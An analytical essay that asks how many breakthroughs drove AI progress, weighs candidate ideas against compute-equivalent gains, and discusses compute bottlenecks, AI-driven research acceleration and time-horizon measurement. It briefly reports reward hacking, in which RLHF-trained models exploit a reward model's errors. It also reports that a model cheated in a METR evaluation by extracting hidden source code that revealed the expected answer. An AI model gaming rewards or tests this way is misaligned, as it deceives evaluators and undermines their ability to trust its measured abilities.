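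Small models could also use long reasoning after being trained on a larger model's outputs. Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on R1's outputs, and it scored 28.9% on the AIME, about three times GPT-4o's score. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% when trained the same way, but only 47.0% when trained directly with reinforcement learning. A strong base model seems to matter more for discovering good reasoning than for carrying it out.

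Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is the strongest candidate for the breakthrough of 2024. It produced most of the improvement on hard mathematics and gave developers a new use for large amounts of compute. The methods were less original. Khatri and colleagues built their best training recipe entirely from existing techniques, and the basic procedure of rewarding successful attempts long predates language models. The new element was models that could write useful reasoning often enough for the procedure to improve it.

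The count of two breakthroughs depends on treating chain-of-thought as a single idea. There is a good case for doing so, because the reinforcement learning works by improving the written steps. But the prompting method and the training method came more than two years apart, and each brought a roughly tenfold gain. Counting them separately already gives three breakthroughs, including the transformer.

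## Which other ideas belong on the list

Splitting chain-of-thought into prompting and training raises the number of breakthroughs above two, and so does adding ideas that the claim leaves out. Scott Alexander's list in Astral Codex Ten adds RLHF, and there is a case for at least six more. The tests are the same as before: a tenfold gain in compute, a new quantity that developers could keep increasing, and a discovery that nobody else was about to make.

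### Residual connections

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that an ordinary neural network with 34 layers made more errors than one with 18, even on the images it had trained on. Adding layers shouldn't make a network worse, because the extra layers could pass their input along unchanged, but training often failed to find that solution.

They solved this by adding the input of each block of layers to its output. If a block receives *x* and its layers compute *F*(*x*), it passes on *F*(*x*) + *x*. For the block to leave its input unchanged, training only has to push *F*(*x*) towards zero. The addition needs no new parameters and almost no compute.

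| Layers | Error without residual connections | Error with them |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Residual connections let He and colleagues train a 152-layer network, and they won the main image-recognition competition of 2015. Vaswani and colleagues later built the same connections into every layer of the transformer.

The gain from residual connections is close to zero at 18 layers. At 34 layers, adding more layers to the ordinary network would not have helped it catch up, though widening it might have closed some of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues note that a compute-equivalent gain can be undefined when the old method stops improving. Residual connections also pass the scaling test, because they let developers build deeper networks. They do badly on timing, because another group published highway networks, which use similar shortcuts with adjustable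 gates, in the same year. The residual connections paper also dates from December 2015, just before the period the two-breakthrough claim covers.

### Pre-training and in-context learning

Before 2018, developers usually trained a language system from scratch for each task, using examples that people had labelled. Pre-training instead starts with self-supervised learning, in which the system learns to predict the next or missing word in ordinary text. This needs no labelling, so developers could use most of the web.

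The gain from pre-training is hard to quantify, because a model trained only on a few thousand labelled examples soon stops benefiting from more compute and might never have caught up with a pre-trained one on many tasks. Pre-training passes the scaling test as clearly as any idea here, since it is what the scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann describe. But it does poorly on timing, because four well-known pre-trained systems appeared in 2018 alone: ULMFiT, ELMo, GPT-1 and BERT.

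The first two used LSTMs, which makes it difficult to treat pre-training as part of the transformer, as Alexander's list does.

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the parameters. GPT-3 made it famous in 2020. Davidson and colleagues estimate that adding a few solved examples to the prompt improved performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, as much as using more than 26 times the training compute. They estimate smaller gains on other benchmarks. The ability came from pre-training and grew with scale. OpenAI didn't add a special mechanism for it, so it is better evidence for the importance of pre-training and scale than for a separate breakthrough.

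### Human feedback and instruction tuning

A pre-trained model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Given a question, it may produce more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
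2. The contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts trained the first model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI trained all sizes of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about 135 times as much compute to pre-train. At equal size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples.

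Davidson and colleagues estimate a more than 3,900-fold gain at following instructions. The estimate is so high partly because larger pre-trained models hardly improve at this, so matching even a modest improvement through size alone would take an enormous amount of compute.

RLHF does worse on the scaling test. Human comparisons are expensive, and OpenAI researchers showed in 2022 that too much training against a reward model makes answers worse, because the model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. On timing, researchers used human preferences to train simulated robots and Atari players in 2017, and language models that summarize text by 2019.

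Instruction tuning is a simpler method, in which a model trains on many existing tasks phrased as instructions. Two groups published large collections of such tasks, FLAN and T0, in 2021. Ouyang and colleagues compared several models with one that had been through only the first of their three training steps. InstructGPT beat that model 73% of the time, while versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0 beat it 30% and 27% of the time. But the comparison used prompts from OpenAI's customers, which InstructGPT's training data resembled more closely than FLAN or T0 did.

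RLHF may have mattered most as preparation for reasoning models. Reasoning training is much like RLHF's third step, reinforcement learning, except that a program that checks answers replaces the reward model. The program is much harder to fool, so developers can train against it for longer.

### Mixture of experts

An ordinary, or dense, network uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. This lets a model have far more parameters without using more compute per token. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes an extreme case, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that uses 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

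Gundlach and colleagues estimate from published comparisons that sparse models improve training-compute efficiency by a factor of at most about 2. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from an institute at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, suggests a much larger gain. It compares a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a sparse one with 36 billion, both trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The sparse model nearly matched the dense one with a seventh of the active parameters, which implies about a seventh of the training compute.

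Mixture of experts accounts for only part of that saving. The sparse model had two other new components, and the dense model was an inefficient baseline, trained on almost 700 tokens per parameter compared with Chinchilla's 20. By the Chinchilla formula, with both exponents at 0.35, a larger dense model could have reached the same loss on less text with about 2.8 times less compute. That would reduce the saving from a factor of 7 to about 2.5, although a better-proportioned sparse model might also have needed less compute.

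So the gain is probably well below tenfold. Mixture of experts does better on the scaling test, because developers can keep adding experts. Its timing is hard to judge, because the mechanism dates from 1991 but most developers adopted it years after Google researchers used it in 2017 to build very large language models, with the experts placed between LSTM layers.

### Self-play and diffusion

AlphaGo began by imitating human players, but its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only through self-play, in a loop with three steps:

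1. A network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses both to look ahead and choose a move.
2. When the game ends, the network trains to predict the search's choices and the winner.
3. The improved network guides the next search, which then plays better still.

DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, so the version with search would almost certainly beat the one without. Ratings don't convert neatly into training compute, but the gain at Go was clearly large. Self-play also passes the scaling test because more compute produces more games to learn from. Researchers at University College London had published a similar training loop for the game Hex a few months earlier. The method works best where the rules are exact and the winner is clear, which has limited its contribution to the rest of AI.

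Diffusion models produce most AI-generated images. In training, a program adds random noise to an image, and a network learns to remove the noise. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. The approach gave developers a stable way to train larger image generators, so it passes the scaling test, but its compute-equivalent gain is unclear. One group proposed the method in 2015, and two others had made closely related versions work well by 2020.

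Diffusion has contributed little to language models so far. *K2-Horizon* uses it to draft several tokens at once, which speeds up text generation by up to 2.2 times without changing the output. So whether diffusion belongs on the list depends on whether the claim is about AI in general or only language models.

### Agents that use tools

An agent is a language model in a loop with other software. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code. The software runs the command and adds the result to the model's context, and the model then generates the next step.

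Davidson and colleagues found gains above ten in three cases. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. This implied a gain of more than 20 and took 0.1% more training compute. WebGPT, which used a web browser to answer questions, had a gain of more than 13. An agent called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on a programming benchmark, but cost about 80 times as much to run. Gains like Toolformer's are large partly because teaching a model arithmetic is an inefficient use of compute when it could use a calculator.

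Agents pass the scaling test because developers can give them more steps and more practice. The K2-Horizon team trained its largest model by reinforcement learning with sandboxes, search engines and simulated users, and a program scored the results. One could therefore see agents as an extension of reasoning training. Agents do poorly on timing because OpenAI, Google and Meta all published early versions between late 2021 and early 2023.

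### How the count depends on the test

| Idea | Gain of at least ten? | New quantity to scale? | Was anyone else close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Very likely | Yes, processors and model size | Partly |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) | Borderline, more than 9 | Partly, length of answers | Yes |
| Reasoning training (2024) | About 10, on checkable tasks | Yes, reinforcement learning and thinking time | Unknown |
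| Residual connections (2015) | Yes, in deep networks | Yes, depth | Yes |
| Pre-training (2018) | Very likely | Yes, unlabelled text | Yes |
| RLHF (2022) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tasks | Hardly | Yes |
| Mixture of experts (2017) | No, about 2 | Partly, number of experts | Unclear |
| Self-play with search (2017) | Very likely, in games | Yes, games | Yes |
| Diffusion (2020) | Unclear | Yes, size of image generators | Yes |
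| Tool-using agents (2021) | Yes, on some tasks | Yes, steps and practice | Yes |

Six ideas pass both the gain test and the scaling test: the transformer, reasoning training, residual connections, pre-training, self-play and agents. Dropping the scaling test would add RLHF to the list, and dropping the gain test instead would add diffusion.

The timing test rules out four of the six ideas in the table and leaves the transformer and reasoning training, the two that the claim names. But neither clearly passes it, so no idea passes all three tests without some doubt. A substitute for the transformer would probably have appeared within a few years, and reasoning training stays on the list mainly because there is so little evidence about who else was close to developing it.

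The answer changes again if a breakthrough must bring broad gains. Self-play helps mainly in games, and reasoning training helps most where answers are easy to check. The transformer and pre-training improve nearly everything a language model does. That also makes two breakthroughs, but only the transformer is on the original list. Pre-training is the strongest candidate for a third entry on that list, and leaving it out is reasonable only if one gives a lot of weight to how many groups had the idea at once.

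### Engineering that a compute-equivalent gain misses

Some advances made large models possible without reducing the number of operations needed to train them. Standard attention code writes the whole table of attention scores to a GPU's main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's faster memory. In one of their tests, it ran almost six times as fast despite performing 13% more operations, so it would look slightly worse than standard attention if compared only by FLOPs.

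Stable training is another example. Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 1.67-fold gain from the AdamW optimizer, but they also found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with plain gradient descent when each adjustment used more than 128 passages, or about 16,000 tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's largest model uses up to 94 million tokens per adjustment.

That model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its training had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in loss that can ruin a run. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers and found two fixes. One routes tokens using slightly older parameters for a while after a spike, and the other caps certain values at 10. DeepSeek says it doesn't yet have a full theory of why either works.

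Such problems are hard to study on small models because they seldom occur there. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team provoked them by training moderate-sized models at four times the best learning rate. The previous design had frequent spikes, while the new one had none. Comparing loss at normal settings could have missed this difference.

### What developers publish

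Any list of ideas also leaves out those that outsiders don't know about. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders learned of reasoning training because OpenAI released a product that visibly depended on it, but an idea that only made a model cheaper or better could stay hidden for years.

Companies that release their models' parameters usually publish more about design. Four such models from 2026 have a good deal in common.

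| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Attention | Residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | Compressed | Four parallel streams |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Recurrent in 69 of 93 layers | Attention over earlier layers |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion / 6 billion | Recurrent in three of every four layers | Four parallel streams with a gate |
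| K2-Horizon (largest) | 375 billion / 23 billion | Standard | Standard |

All four use mixture of experts and keep some form of attention. Sebastian Raschka observes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that most of the changes in K3 and similar models make them cheaper to run. With a million-token context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as the company's previous model. Moonshot went further in November with K3.1 Pro. In the 24 layers where K3 used full attention, each token now attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions, which the model selects.

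Raschka's exception is the residual connections. In the standard design, the network adds up the outputs of all its layers with equal weight, so each layer's share of the total shrinks as the network gets deeper. K3 instead uses attention to weight the outputs of earlier parts of the network. Raschka reports that this improves results slightly and adds about 4% overhead to training.

DeepSeek and Qwen carry four parallel streams from layer to layer instead of one. DeepSeek also mixes the streams between layers, which can make training unstable. If each of its 61 layers enlarged the numbers by 10%, they would end up about 335 times as large. DeepSeek prevents this by requiring the mixing weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1 in every row and column of the mixing matrix.

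These designs might eventually let developers benefit from much deeper networks. *DepthBench* (2026) tested models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. Making a model deeper and narrower at the same size hurt its performance with standard residual connections, but greater depth kept helping with parallel streams or attention over every earlier layer. The benefit was less evident in two modified versions, DeepSeek's constrained streams and Moonshot's attention over blocks of layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that Moonshot's K3 groups its 93 layers into only eight blocks.

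Combining changes has produced larger gains. Moonshot credits K3's new design, training methods and data with making it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next used about a ninth of the training compute of Alibaba's previous flagship, yet scored higher on 8 of 14 benchmarks and at most 2.6 points lower on the others. The reduction in compute comes from several changes at once, and the new model also trained on only a third as many tokens. In a more controlled test, the Qwen team trained two smaller models on 480 billion tokens each. The one with recurrent layers averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks, against 49.9% for the one with full attention.

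None of the four papers describes a single change on the scale of the transformer. They are also incomplete evidence. *K2-Horizon* notes that developers of open models rarely disclose how they prepared their data, and Patel and Han found that data preparation was the larger source of recent progress in pre-training. Moonshot says K3 still trails the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The closed models' lead could come from more compute, better data or an unpublished idea, and the open papers can't show which.

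## Whether new ideas can be found without more compute

If researchers can't recognise a good idea without enough compute to test it, then growth in compute is partly responsible for the ideas too, and credit for progress can't be divided cleanly between ideas and compute. A slowdown in compute would then also delay any idea that is still missing.

### Why discovery might need scale

An improvement that matters at 10^23 FLOP can look harmful at 10^17. Suppose a new design is half as compute-efficient as the old one at 10^17 FLOP, but its relative efficiency rises 1.8-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The new design breaks even at about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP and is 17 times as efficient at 10^23. A researcher limited to 10^17 FLOP would probably drop it.

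Testing several small sizes would help. In this example the gain is 0.15 at 10^15 FLOP, 0.28 at 10^16 and 0.5 at 10^17, so the trend is visible even though the new design does worse at all three sizes. But real measurements are noisy, and a promising trend can stop. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Developers therefore need expensive tests to find out which ones still work at large scale.

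Chain-of-thought's worked examples more than tripled the largest PaLM model's arithmetic score but slightly lowered the smallest one's, so a laboratory with only the small model would have concluded that the method didn't work. Epoch AI similarly argues that people could have thought of RLHF and reasoning training while models were small, and in some cases did, but needed larger models to see whether the ideas would work.

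### What known innovations cost to test

The transformer is a good example of a new idea found without more compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that training all the models for the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/165 of the compute Google had used for its translation system GNMT the year before. Even if the team had run 100 times as many experiments as it published, it would have used less compute than GNMT did.

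Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each, he read the original paper, added up the compute for every model the researchers trained, and recorded how many operations per second their hardware could perform.

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimizer | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
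| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| Rotary position codes | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla's rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Barnett then considered two limits on compute. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a limit of eight H100s, the Nvidia GPU that many developers used in 2024.

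The first of these results is weaker than it looks. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and didn't require training a full model. Of the other 27, little more than a third could have been developed with the compute used for GPT-2. Some of the nine also needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, testing one method of spreading training across chips took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

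Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, total compute also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and seven of the eight from 2024 used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, at least 1,500 times as much as the transformer. This could mean that ideas that need little compute are running out, or only that researchers use whatever compute they have. Compute for frontier training runs grew faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, so the published experiments have probably become smaller relative to frontier runs.

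Barnett counts only the compute that successful papers report, which leaves out failed experiments and often the later runs that confirmed a result at scale. His figure for Chinchilla's rule is less than a fifth of the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla itself, so it must exclude the run that showed the rule worked. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have made the same discoveries. His list also covers only pre-training and open models. It therefore supports the claim that the transformer took little compute to discover, but it doesn't cover chain-of-thought, the breakthrough for which scale seems to have mattered most.

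If the transformer was so cheap, researchers might have found it sooner. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks they could have found it two years earlier. Many researchers already saw attention as a way to train in parallel and to pass information across long texts. Barnett cites growth of about 1.3-fold a year in the compute a dollar buys, so the same experiments would have cost only about 1.7 times as much in 2015 as in 2017, and the cost of compute doesn't explain the delay. But Douglas hasn't finished the essay in which he argues that the transformer could have come sooner, and an idea always looks more obvious afterwards.

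### Can researchers replace compute?

A company that is short of compute for experiments could hire more researchers to choose its experiments carefully. How well that works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If it is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon run out of experiments they can run.

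Suppose a company starts with one unit each of researchers and compute, weighted equally in the standard economic formula, and then gets ten times as many researchers with no more compute. Its effective research effort rises 4.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, but only 1.8-fold if it is 0.5. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double the effort, and at zero the extra researchers add nothing.

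Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. (An intelligence explosion is rapid progress caused by AI improving itself.) When they measured compute in operations, the elasticity was 2.58, so the two were strong substitutes. They got −0.10 when they instead measured compute in experiments the size of a frontier training run, on the assumption that larger models need larger tests. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers and compute looked like almost perfect complements.

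The same history can support both answers, depending on whether compute is measured in operations or in frontier-sized experiments. Suppose wages stay the same and the price of an operation halves, while the largest training runs grow tenfold and each researcher uses ten times as much compute. In operations, companies responded to the halved price by buying ten times as much compute per researcher, which implies an elasticity of 3.3. In frontier-sized experiments, each researcher runs as many as before even though each one costs five times as much, so companies seem to have ignored the price, which implies an elasticity of zero.

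Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had one news report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. The second estimate depends heavily on this assumption, which fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance. The first depends less on it, but fell below the dividing line, to 0.89, when they calculated compute prices differently. Taking the size of frontier models into account also changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if operations were the right measure.

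Theoretical work hasn't settled the question either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists compute for experiments among several possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves such compute out of its model but acknowledges that it could limit progress.

The second version suggests a way around the limit. If researchers can predict how a frontier model will behave from experiments a thousandth of its size, they can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant, but AI systems might become better at it than people.

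### AI systems as researchers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how efficiently AI models use compute for experiments. It has eight research tasks, such as choosing pre-training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test describes an experiment, and a second model writes the code, runs it and reports the result. This repeats until the first model has used 40 hours on one H100 or 120 hours have passed. The second model is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which separates skill at designing experiments from skill at programming.

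Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same programming model. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about 17 GPU-hours to match a score that took the expert 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much, mainly because the experts' salaries were high.

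This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of compute, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that pace hasn't increased. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching expert results, but their ability to exceed those results has improved much more slowly.

The tasks were small and had clear scores, which usually took less than ten minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, though four tasks are too few for a statistically significant result. The models also didn't have to choose which problems were worth solving or predict whether a result would hold at a larger scale. They may not be ready to make such predictions, since Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to see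 how much the result varied by chance. The people behind the strongest human runs measured this variation first and ignored any improvement smaller than it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR investigation, which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. If that is right, AI can speed up research without a matching increase in the size of training runs.

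Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic also removed the analysis behind that conclusion. Outsiders therefore can't check whether compute for experiments was starting to run short.

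### Has AI found an idea as large as the transformer?

On the public evidence, AI doesn't seem to have produced an idea for training AI as big as the transformer. Whitfill and Wu give a smaller example from 2025, when AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Making training ten times as fast would take about 230 such cuts, even if each had its full effect. AlphaEvolve's result is more than a year old, and later systems may well have done better in unpublished work. But a company could double its pace of progress through many modest improvements alone.

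To assess originality, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions that AI models had made on their tasks. Many adjusted an existing recipe or combined published components, and some changed a component, but none contained an entirely new one. About 1,600 other experiments from the best runs didn't contain one either.

A shortage of compute probably wasn't the reason. An H100 running at a third of its top speed performs about 5 × 10^19 operations in 40 hours, slightly more than the published experiments on the transformer took. The tasks may have rewarded careful tuning more than invention, since the human experts' submissions contained no new components either.

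A large advance might not require a new component. The transformer combined attention from 2014 with residual connections from 2015 and removed the recurrent network, so this classification might have counted it as a combination or a modification. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI already excels, where persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields turn up many results people had missed. AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. In December 2025 Patel thought it very implausible that AI without a child's ability to learn could solve the problem of human-like learning, but by November 2026 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

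Three researchers were more cautious that September in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that a model able to write far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the model's weaker judgement still holds the work back. Beren Millidge worried that models might master every benchmark without generalizing to the real world, though he thought this unlikely. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, asked how far the transformer with reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large, progress may depend on an invention that today's models can't make.

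In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary of the discussion, 张 reports that O'Neill distinguished research with a measurable goal from open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the goal beforehand. His example of open-ended science was the choice to pursue intelligence by predicting the next word in a large body of text, when DeepMind was pursuing it through games. Millidge added that AI would have to set its own goals, judge the results and set new goals, and keep doing this for a long time without going astray.

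This doubt is reasonable for some future ideas, but it applies less well to the transformer and chain-of-thought. The transformer's inventors were trying to improve translation, which had a standard score, and the developers of reasoning models could measure success on mathematics problems. An automated search could have pursued either goal, though it might not have found the same solution.

### How fast a missing idea would arrive

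If the missing idea shows its value in small experiments, as the transformer did, the time needed to find it depends mainly on how many capable researchers are looking and how well they look. AI could then shorten the search a great deal. According to 张, all three researchers thought it credible that AI researchers' productivity would rise tenfold within two years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if research keeps speeding up without running short of anything else, including compute.

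If an idea works only near the frontier of scale, how soon it is found depends on how many large experiments developers can afford. Epoch AI leans towards this view and expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, though not strong enough to rule out an intelligence explosion. It also suggests that better data or training environments might avoid some of the bottleneck. If training runs stopped growing but the compute a dollar buys kept growing 1.3-fold a year, the rate Barnett cites, an experiment of a fixed size would become about 23% cheaper each year. But an idea that needed a model larger than any yet trained would remain undiscovered.

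The most likely case seems to be a mixture, in which small experiments produce candidate ideas and large ones show which of them work. Suppose people would need four years of small experiments and then one year of large ones to find the idea. If AI made the small experiments ten times as fast but didn't speed up the large ones, the wait would fall from five years to 1.4. Making the small experiments 100 times as fast would only reduce it to just over a year. An estimate based on Lindy's law can't distinguish between these cases.

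## How to tell whether broad automation needs another idea

The time it would take to find a missing idea matters only if one is missing. Researchers can check whether broad automation needs another idea by sampling the work people do at computers, giving it to an AI system and grading the results.

### Measuring broad automation

A direct measurement would take a random sample of the tasks people do at computers and weight each task by the hours people spend on it. An AI system and a competent employee would both do every task, and judges would compare the results without knowing whose was whose. AI would have reached broad automation once it did at least as well as the employee, for no more money, on tasks that take up more than half of the hours.

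The weighting matters because a job can sound simpler than it is. When Patel interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu in April 2025, Erdil expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of that year but didn't think this would have much economic effect. He said even travel agents spend only a small part of their time on booking.

The cost should include checking the AI's work and redoing what it gets wrong. Suppose an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *v*, a person would charge *h* for the task, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. Trying the AI first costs *a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h* on average, which is less than *h* when

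*p* > (*a* + *v*)/*h*

If a task costs $400 to do by hand, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the result costs $60, the AI needs to succeed only 20% of the time to break even. If the check costs $200, it needs to succeed 55% of the time. AI can therefore be worth using on tasks it usually fails, as long as its failures are easy to spot, and heavy use can come well before broad automation.

Attempts can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. One person can run many agents at once, so this figure isn't the cost of a single task, but it is a reason to measure cost instead of assuming AI is cheap.

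Business adoption of AI is a separate matter. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey in which 78% of firms said they used AI. Their executives reported almost no net effect on employment over three years and estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth. One could take this as a sign that AI still lacks something essential.

But Orrell also reports World Bank figures that 42.7% of US firms use AI, compared with 23.4% of formal Indian firms. Companies in both countries can buy largely the same models, so model capabilities probably don't explain the difference. The World Bank points to workers' skills, electricity and broadband. Because adoption can be slow for many such reasons, slow adoption doesn't prove that an idea is missing. Erdil similarly told Patel that extrapolating from the share of the economy AI has automated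 so far would put full automation centuries away, and he doesn't believe that either.

### Do scores on long tasks keep rising?

If existing methods are enough, scores on long, realistic work should keep rising as developers scale those methods up. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. One can write the curve as

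*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon completes 80% of 10-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. A long horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model is reliable.

In April 2025 Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu that horizons were doubling every seven months. METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have horizons of about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

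The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

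The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive. It matters less for recent growth, which has been among longer tasks, where difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take.

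Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show that existing methods are enough. METR's series starts with models from 2019, so it includes the arrival of reasoning models. Anyone who extends the whole trend assumes that ideas of that size will keep coming. The rise since early 2025 is better evidence, because developers already had reasoning training by then, but they may also have had ideas they didn't publish.

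### Results on companies' own work

A program can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the less tidy tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated share of these tasks that agents finished without human help, shown in the first two rows below. The other two rows give rough horizons, calculated by fitting the type of curve METR uses to each month's two success rates.

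| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
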